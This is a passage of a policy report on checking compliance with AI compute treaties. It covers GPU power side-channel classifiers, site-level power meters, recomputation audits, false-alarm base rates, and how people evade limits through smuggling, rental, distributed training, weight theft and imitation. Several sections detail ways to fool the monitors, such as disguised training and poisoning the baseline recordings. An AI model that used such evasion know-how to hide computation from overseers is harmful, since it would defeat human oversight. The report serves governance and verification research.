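In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They also made 680 recordings of disguised training. When they left each disguise out of the classifier's training in turn, it caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time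 and the fourth, again diluted LoRA, 48 to 88% of the time.

Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during the weight update raised the last figure to at least 98%. The researchers tuned that rule on their own recordings, so it may do worse on others. The disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69%. But the method requires access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence on site.

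### Checking against a declaration

A classifier may miss a disguise that nobody has thought of. Kimpson (2026) tested an alternative in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The operator declares all permitted work, the inspector records what that work looks like, and a monitor raises an alarm at anything else. The monitor learned from recordings of inference and idle time on one H200, with no examples of training. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

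That false-alarm rate is less impressive than it looks because the chip was active for only half an hour of those 8.8 hours. Half an hour without an alarm is still compatible with about six false alarms per hour of inference. The test also used a single small model, with 168 million parameters. A company serving dozens of models would have to let the inspector record each one over several days, because recordings from a single session matched later work poorly.

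An operator could also sabotage the recordings that set the monitor's alarm level. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings, the monitor missed all the training in one run where training and inference shared the chip. It raised no extra alarms that might have warned the inspector, and it would have passed a simple test because it still caught undisguised training. Inspectors would have to watch the recording closely. Baker, Kulp and colleagues, in a 2025 report on verifying AI agreements, suggest making the recordings on the inspectors' own hardware instead. That would prevent this kind of sabotage, but the recordings would then have to match chips that the inspectors had never measured.

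### One meter for a whole site

Few governments would let foreign inspectors attach a probe to every chip. A meter on the site's main power supply would be much less intrusive. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows the once-a-second rhythm of training even when its speed changes. The detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs using five minutes of data from a meter that takes at least two readings a second, with false alarms on 1% of lawful samples.

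Of the eight disguises tested, only large variations in the amount of work per training step defeated the detector. The best version hid training in 73% of five-minute samples, but over a whole day the detector still caught 87% of these runs, with false alarms on roughly one lawful day in a thousand. In a small experiment, the disguise also required 93% more compute to train a model equally well.

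All the power data in this study was simulated, though, and the researchers had to invent the part that represents inference. Some lawful work, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, may have a similar rhythm and set off the detector. Batteries that smooth the site's power could hide the rhythm from a meter outside them.

Power is a much poorer guide to how much computation took place. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the same team measured the energy an NVIDIA A100 uses per operation. A 16-bit operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers being processed, and a hidden 8-bit operation could take as little as 0.51.

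Suppose declared 16-bit work uses 42% of the chip's capacity. The inspector has to accept the higher energy figure as legitimate, so an owner who does the work at the lower figure can use the difference for hidden operations. That allows hidden work equal to 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51, or 90% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. Uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds another 26%, bringing the total to 116%. The total can exceed 100% because the hidden 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so they fit into the unused time.

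This is a worst case, and a schedule the team actually constructed hid 41%. If the inspector can re-run the declared work and impose other restrictions, the worst case falls to 5.9%. But if that figure also held for H100s, 5.9% of the capacity of 10,000 of them would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 20 days.

### Repeating part of the work

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a check that would reveal much more than power does. It has four steps:

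1. At random times, each chip saves a copy of the model weights in its memory and records a fingerprint of them that the owner cannot alter.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data in order, the settings and regular copies of the full weights.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and ask for the transcript that produced each fingerprint.
4. They choose a few short segments of the transcript, repeat the training from the start of each segment, and check that the result is close to the weights the owner recorded at the end.

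The match is only approximate because small hardware differences accumulate. An inspector who trusts the transcript can find out how much compute the run took, whether the data included examples of hacking, how much of the training was reinforcement learning, and how the finished model performs on tests.

The inspectors need to find only one chip that took part. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s secretly trains a model to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the MIRI limit. Fingerprints from the first half of the run prove nothing, because the company could have stopped at the limit. At the speed Shavit assumes, the second half would occupy 386 chips for 30 days. If each chip saves its weights about once every ten days, 95% of those chips will hold evidence by the end. A randomly chosen chip then has a 0.37% chance of holding evidence, and the chance of finding at least one such chip among *n* is

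1 − (1 − 0.0037)ⁿ.

This reaches 90% at about 630 chips a month, or roughly 7,600 a year.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could do this for the whole world if the limit were 10²⁵ FLOP and there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The MIRI limit would require about 2,300 inspectors, ten times Shavit's estimate. That is a large number, but many police forces employ more people.

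The mathematics of sampling is easier than verifying that a transcript is genuine. Researchers have fooled an earlier version of the re-computation check, and Shavit knew of no provably secure version. For example, an owner might present one long run as several short ones. Inspectors could prevent that by requiring every run to start from random weights that they can reproduce. They could also make the owner commit to the training data in advance, but this doesn't work well for reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its own training data. This weakness matters more now than in 2023, because reinforcement learning took up much of the work on models like Beam.

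Chips running climate models have no weights to save, and Shavit had no reliable way to tell them from chips training a neural network. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt at first, but inspectors would need to know what the chips were running to decide which to exempt. Inspectors could use the newer power tests to choose which supposed climate simulations to examine.

Re-computation and the readings that Rahman and Tajdari used both depend on accurate reports from the chips. H100s already count their operations and measure their traffic, according to Ansari, but engineers designed these counters to find bugs, not to resist a dishonest owner. Secure hardware could sign the reports, as the guarantee processor would, but Shavit still wants inspectors to check the sampled chips' serial numbers in person and look for tampering.

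### A thousand false alarms

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if forbidden jobs are rare. Suppose a cloud company's customers run 100,000 lawful jobs and 10 forbidden ones. A classifier that catches all 10 but wrongly flags 1% of lawful jobs will raise 1,010 alarms, and only 10 of them will be real.

| Lawful jobs flagged | Forbidden jobs caught | False alarms | Real cases |
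|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 1,000 | 1 alarm in 101 |
| 3.06% (Rahman and Tajdari) | 98.9% | 3,060 | 1 alarm in 310 |
| 1% | 43% (hardest disguise) | 1,000 | 1 alarm in 234 |
| 0.01% | 100% | 10 | 1 alarm in 2 |

In Rahman and Tajdari's own tests, 97% of alarms were correct. That share is higher mainly because 62% of their runs were training, whereas only one job in 10,000 is forbidden in this example.

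A cloud company also faces the problem that most training is lawful. If its customers ran 100,000 jobs and a third were small training runs, a perfect training detector would flag more than 33,000 of them. Billing records would help far more than a better classifier, because a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation, and very few customers buy that much. If the company could link accounts belonging to the same customer, it could ignore nearly everyone else and ask the few large buyers what they were doing.

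Inspectors should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to investigate, never as proof. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate and which often has an innocent explanation.

### Data centres, cloud customers and private machines

Monitoring is most practical at large data centres. If there were 300 worldwide with one meter each, and each meter gave about one false alarm per thousand days, as in the simulation, inspectors would have about 110 false alarms a year to investigate. Probes on individual chips would need much better software. At the rate in Kimpson's test, probes at a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour unless the inspectors combined the readings.

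Cloud companies have far more customers to watch, but unlike a foreign inspector, they control the machines, know who is paying, and can suspend a suspicious job while they ask about it. The existing classifiers seem most useful here, and a government could require cloud companies to use them without waiting for new chips.

Owners of private machines, by contrast, control the hardware, run whatever they like and have not declared any of it, so an inspector cannot check their computing against declared work. Rahman and Tajdari also found that classifiers trained on consumer cards often failed on data-centre chips, and that results carried over poorly between different consumer cards. If 300 million people had monitored computers and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of them each year, three million innocent people would come under suspicion.

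Detecting training wouldn't help much either, because the main worry about home computers is that someone will run a dangerous model they have downloaded. None of these experiments tested whether a monitor could distinguish a forbidden model from a permitted one while both were answering questions. A monitor would probably have to look at the weights or the text to do that reliably. Shavit leaves personal computers out of the plan for this reason, and considers surveillance of them "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

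### Keeping secrets from the inspector

An inspector's power meter could also be used to steal secrets from companies and governments, even though it doesn't read their code. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used similar physical signals to recover the design and weights of neural networks. A probe that takes fewer readings per second might leak less. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 as many readings, but they did not test how much a spy could learn from the slower signal.

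Re-computation is much more intrusive, since someone has to handle the weights and the training data. Shavit suggests doing it on a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection. The owner would first give the inspectors only fingerprints of the transcript, and later load the transcript itself into the cluster. The cluster would confirm that it matched the fingerprints, repeat the chosen segments and report only whether the run had passed. Inspectors could also examine chips at a neutral site, with their storage removed, instead of entering the data centre.

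Both sides would have to trust the cluster completely, and building one that the United States and China both trusted might be as hard as building the chips. Owners would also need to store many copies of the weights, which may take up terabytes each, and spend compute on the checks. Shavit thinks companies would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% overhead. Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the trusted cluster, but in 2023 they were far too slow for large training runs.

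### A trial on real data centres

Nobody has publicly tested these methods together on a large cluster whose owner was trying to cheat. A convincing trial would use several working data centres with at least a thousand AI chips each. A well-funded team that knew exactly how the detectors worked would try to hide training runs among the ordinary work, without telling the inspectors when. The inspectors could use site meters, sampled chips and re-computation, as they would under a treaty.

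A trial of moderate size would be enough. If the inspectors caught 29 out of 29 hidden runs, they could be 95% confident of catching at least 90% of similar runs in future. They would need about 3,000 lawful days without a false alarm, or 300 days at each of ten sites, to show with the same confidence that false alarms occur on fewer than one lawful day in a thousand. The hidden runs should include reinforcement learning and diluted LoRA, since these are the hardest cases for re-computation and for classifiers.

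If the inspectors succeeded and the owners' secrets stayed safe, governments could ban training and still let data centres keep many chips. If the team could repeatedly hide runs at an extra cost of, say, 20%, a government that wanted to prevent such runs would have to limit the number of chips at each site instead. As a first step, Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure real training on many chips with an outside meter, but as of October 2026 they did not have the hardware.

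## How each restriction is evaded, and whether a breach can be undone

Inspectors can check only the computers they know about. Someone who wants to build or run a forbidden model can avoid inspection by getting chips that nobody has counted, or a copy of a model that nobody controls. The longest record of people doing this with chips comes from the American export controls on China. These controls are an imperfect test for a treaty because they aim to keep one country behind rather than stop everyone from building dangerous AI, and because China's government does not want to enforce them.

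### Smuggled chips

A year after the controls began, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) estimated that Chinese buyers could smuggle in thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. It hoped that enforcement could hold the number to tens or hundreds, well below what one AI laboratory needs. But CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) found that smuggling was probably large enough to undermine the controls significantly. Its central estimate for 2024 was 140,000 chips, with a 90% range from 20,000 to 800,000.

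The research organisation Epoch AI has since made a higher estimate. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that hardware with the computing capacity of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. First it added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scaled up the total using a guess that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. Then it multiplied the number of dealers in China by the amount each one probably sells. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000. The estimates are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows the true detection rate, and two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged chips.

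In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people over the larger of these cases. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. At least $510 million worth of these servers went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. One of the accused is a co-founder of the manufacturer, which Epoch AI identifies as Supermicro. The department stresses that these are only accusations.

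If the allegations are true, inspectors can visit a warehouse without noticing that the servers are gone. The manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025, and the Commerce Department later inspected it. Before these visits, the accused allegedly set out thousands of dummy servers with serial-number labels to replace the real ones, which had already left for China. An inspector who counted boxes and read labels would have found nothing wrong. A dummy cannot answer a cryptographic challenge, so the location checks that Congress is considering would probably have exposed the fraud.

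The other large case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia. It imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors, but NVIDIA counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Customs records also hint at diversion. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit trade, searched six months of government records for diverted chips and warns that such records almost certainly understate the problem.

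Allowing legal sales of an older chip does not seem to have satisfied the demand. NVIDIA says its licences to sell the H200 in China attracted little interest, and Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that those sales made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue in the second quarter. Pressure from Beijing to buy Chinese chips may explain part of the low interest. Buyers on the grey market in 2025 most wanted the newer B200.

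A strict treaty could fail with far less smuggling. One Chinese dealer told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. A company with 250 H100s could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the MIRI draft bans training, in about four months.

### Chips rented abroad

A company can get around a hardware restriction by renting chips in another country and bringing home only the finished model. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data. They planned to build AI models in data centres there and take them back to China. The finished models would have been small enough to carry in hand luggage.

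The smuggling estimates don't include chips rented remotely, which may soon matter almost as much as smuggled ones. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

The Commerce Department issued its November 2026 rule to close this route. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or in one of about twenty other restricted countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that this limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share their work. The rule can also cover chips already installed in a data centre if the owner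 later starts renting them to such a company. Advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil also need a licence, unless they are for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve restricted customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The Tech Portal says Chinese companies tried to reserve capacity abroad in anticipation of the rule.

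A limit of 750 chips makes sense for a government that wants to stay ahead of Chinese developers, since frontier models need many thousands. It would be far too high for the MIRI draft, because 750 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 39 days. A customer could also rent a few hundred chips from each of several companies. If the sites trained one model together, the rule would count them as linked, but someone would first have to notice that they shared a customer. Ansari compares this to splitting up bank deposits to avoid money-laundering checks.

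The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that selling chips to a company operating inside the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. The Commerce Department therefore has few ways to stop restricted customers from renting chips located in the United States. Carnegie suspects that the government left remote access open on purpose, so that it can see what Chinese companies are doing and can withdraw the access later.

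Regulators can stop chip rental more easily than smuggling, because a rented chip stays with an owner whom the government can pressure. The owner can cut off the customer in minutes, though the customer keeps any model it has already downloaded.

### Chips made in China

China can also make its own chips, which avoids the need to deceive an exporter or a cloud company. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. Their combined rated capacity equals that of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of the capacity NVIDIA will produce. Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as an H100, which NVIDIA began shipping in 2022.

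Memory is Huawei's main obstacle. Only about 240,000 of those 1.5 million chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Half will use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay near 1% of NVIDIA's through 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times China's whole supply of this memory in 2028, its output would reach about 11% of NVIDIA's.

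Controls on chipmaking machines have held much better than controls on chips. Dealers can sell chips by the hundred, whereas an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine is about the size of a bus and needs regular attention from ASML's engineers. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese-made machines to match it until after 2030.

Huawei is far behind NVIDIA, but it could still make enough chips to exceed a treaty's compute limit. On paper, a tenth of its 2026 output could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about eight hours. Foreign export controls cannot keep China below a limit that low, so the MIRI plan needs China's government to enforce the limit.

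The shortage hasn't stopped Chinese developers either. Graylin, who considers the export controls a disappointment, writes in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that scarce compute is now "a managed condition rather than a crisis" for them. They still want better chips and may be getting them. Singh reports that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in a social media post that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The post is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the smuggling and rental figures.

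### Training spread over many sites

People can also get around a limit on large clusters by using many small ones. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two ways to do this. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many parties contribute machines.

Training a model across many sites is difficult because the chips have to exchange so much data. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) over ordinary internet connections would take 5,000 years if the chips combined their changes to the weights after every step. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for a while and then exchange a compressed summary of the changes. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), these methods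 could in theory train large models at less than 100 megabits per second. Connections in a modern data centre carry 400 gigabits per second or more.

Covenant-72B shows what people have achieved so far by pooling their chips. Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) reports in his newsletter, *ImportAI 449*, that about 20 participants, each with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, trained this 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens. That comes to about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly half the MIRI draft's threshold for banning training. Clark thinks the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but is outdated now.

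The participants spent little time communicating. BlockEden.xyz's *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that each round took about 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier and much smaller decentralised model, needed 8.3 minutes of communication per round. The 94.5% figure doesn't account for any learning lost because the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. The developer, Covenant AI, says its model competes with models trained in one place on similar or larger budgets, which would mean this loss is modest.

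The largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4, a leading model from xAI, according to an Epoch AI finding cited in *Import AI 439* (Clark, 2026). A government that cares only about the most capable models can ignore this evasion route for now.

The MIRI draft can't, because its limits are so low. Each Covenant participant's eight B200s had the capacity of about 18 H100s, just above the level at which the draft requires monitoring. With six chips each, they would all have been below it. Covenant AI's network had an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in January 2026, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 13 days.

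Secrecy would be harder to arrange than bandwidth. Covenant AI recruited in public, while an illegal project would have to find dozens of chip owners it could trust and keep them all quiet. The pool of potential recruits is also small. Macrocosmos, another company in the field, says in its announcement *Orion-100B* that a Covenant participant's chips cost about $50 an hour and that almost nobody can afford to join. Macrocosmos claims to have since run distributed pretraining at the 100-billion-parameter scale.

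Governments are unlikely to ban distributed training, since some have good reasons to want it. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, present it as a way for Europe to train frontier models on chips in several countries, and advise the EU's AI Office to monitor how it develops. Ansari warns that if the technique keeps improving, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

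### Copied and stolen weights

A restriction on software can fail without any of this effort. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models only to researchers it had approved. About a week later somebody posted the weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but it could not delete the ones people had already downloaded.

If a developer keeps the weights on its own servers, a thief has to break in or get help from an employee, and then copy out a large file. Beam's weights take up about 250 GB at 4 bits per parameter, which would take five and a half hours to copy over a 100-megabit-per-second connection. The model's answers use much less bandwidth. In Reflection's test, 64 simultaneous sessions produced only about 0.1 megabits of text per second, so a provider could cap the server's outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second without customers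 noticing. Copying the weights would then take 23 days, unless the thief copied different parts of the file from many servers at once. Anthropic announced limits on outgoing traffic for this purpose in 2025.

A successful thief gets the whole result of a training run that may have taken thousands of chips and several months. An intelligence agency would probably keep the file to itself, so two parties would have the model instead of one. A hacker who wanted attention would publish it, and any number of people could then have it.

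### Imitation and false identities

People can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training another model on its answers. In 2023 a Stanford team collected 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model and used them to train the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions, for less than $600 in total. Researchers at Berkeley soon found that such imitations copied ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. The method has worked better for reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller open models on about 800,000 examples, mostly from its R1 model, and they became much better at mathematics.

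Providers forbid customers to do this with hosted models, so imitators hide who they are. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, about what a busy programmer might produce, so a provider has to link the accounts before it can detect the copying.

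Training on this much text takes little hardware. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on them would take about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which 16 H100s could complete in less than four weeks. That is well below the MIRI draft's cap of 10²³ FLOP on this kind of further training. But the imitator must start with a capable model, and that model would learn only what the collected answers contain.

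### Foreign hosts and rediscovery

Customers can get around a ban on hosting by using foreign models, as they could in June with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The US government could restrict foreign models too. Singh reports that American policymakers have discussed limits on Chinese open-weight models and that developers in China are worried.

Some models may soon run without an identifiable host. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes networks, such as Petals, that divide a single request among machines in different places. Each machine does too little work to attract attention, though together they might do as much as a large data centre. The paper proposes regulating the chips as a fallback for such networks.

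Developers can also find a secret method for themselves. OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained the model. Four months later DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well, together with its weights and a description of the method. OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, so R1 may not have been a fully independent discovery. Even so, o1's release gave anyone looking for such a method a valuable hint by showing that one existed.

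A research ban faces the same problem when researchers move abroad. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft treaty, worries that even a few leading researchers could greatly strengthen a project in a country that had not signed. It wants the ban to apply to people anywhere, so that an American who did forbidden research in such a country would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer work. A country outside the treaty could still offer them more money, and would have no duty to hand them over.

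### How long a limit on access lasts

The gap between open and closed models roughly measures how long a government can keep a capability from the public by restricting access. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a gap of four to seven months on tasks related to cyberattacks.

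Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations on 9 June 2026. If the institute's range applied to it, anyone would be able to download a model with similar cyber abilities between October 2026 and January 2027. A delay of a few months helps the organisations with access to Mythos 5, because they can repair weaknesses in their software before attackers have an equally good tool. The same delay does very little against superintelligence, which would be just as dangerous the following year.

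These gaps come from a period when developers could publish freely, Chinese companies could rent American chips, and imitators faced little risk of punishment. A government that restricted all three might lengthen the gaps. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open models, if their developers train for the tests.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will remain three to four years behind NVIDIA's until at least 2030. Export controls have helped to hold back Chinese chipmaking by years, but the best open models, many of them Chinese, are only months behind the best closed models. Smuggled and rented chips explain some of the difference, as do imitation and better methods, which border controls can't stop.

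### Breaches compared

| Breach | Who must cooperate | Trace it leaves | What one breach yields | Can anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled chips | A buyer, shippers and usually a front company | Sales records, missing chips, power use | The use of those chips, by one holder at a time | Yes, if the authorities can seize the chips |
| Rented chips | A customer and a cloud company | Bills and ownership records | Computing power while the rental lasts | Yes, the owner can end access at once |
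| Domestic chips | A government and a whole industry | Factories and purchases of machines | A lasting supply | Hardly, though others can withhold machines and memory |
| Training over many sites | Several to dozens of chip owners | Internet traffic, talkative participants | One model, so far well below the frontier | Only until training ends |
| Published weights | One developer | A public announcement | The whole model, for everyone | No |
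| Stolen weights | One insider or a team of hackers | Perhaps an unusual transfer | The whole model, for the thief | Only if someone finds every copy |
| Imitation | One developer with many accounts | Account records | Part of the model's ability | No, though the provider can close the accounts |
| Rediscovery | One research team | Papers, hiring, use of compute | A method, which still needs chips | No |

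### Whether hardware rules hold better

Supporters of hardware restrictions can point out that chip controls fail gradually. If smugglers get a tenth of the chips they want, they get a tenth of the computing power. But if a single copy of a model survives, it can be duplicated to replace all the others.

Stolen or smuggled chips also lose value over time. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects that the stock held by countries outside a treaty would shrink as chips wore out and fell behind newer ones. Epoch AI finds that new AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months worldwide. Smugglers may have moved 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, which would have been 3% of the world's total at the time. NVIDIA's 2026 production alone is enough to halve that share. This is more reassuring to a government that wants to stay ahead than to one that fears AI reaching a fixed level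 of capability, because old chips don't get slower.

Although chips can be seized, American officials who locate smuggled ones in China have no way to collect them, because selling export-controlled chips is legal there. They can still prosecute the sellers and cut off further supplies. A treaty that included China would oblige Chinese police to find the chips. Under the MIRI proposal, a country that refused to sign would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or disabling of its hardware, which might start a war.

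Hosted models are the clearest exception to the claim that hardware is easier to control. The United States has restricted chip sales to China for four years, yet hundreds of thousands of chips have probably arrived there anyway. The US order against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 took effect within hours because one American company held all the copies. Secret weights on guarded servers are easier to withdraw than chips that have been resold several times, but a single theft of the weights would permanently end that advantage.

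Once someone trains a model on smuggled chips, authorities also have a file to restrict. They can seize the chips, but they can't take back a model that has been copied. The time they have to find the chips before training finishes depends on how many are missing. With 250 H100s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about four months, so monthly inspections would offer several chances to find them. With 10,000, the run takes three days, and inspectors would probably arrive too late.
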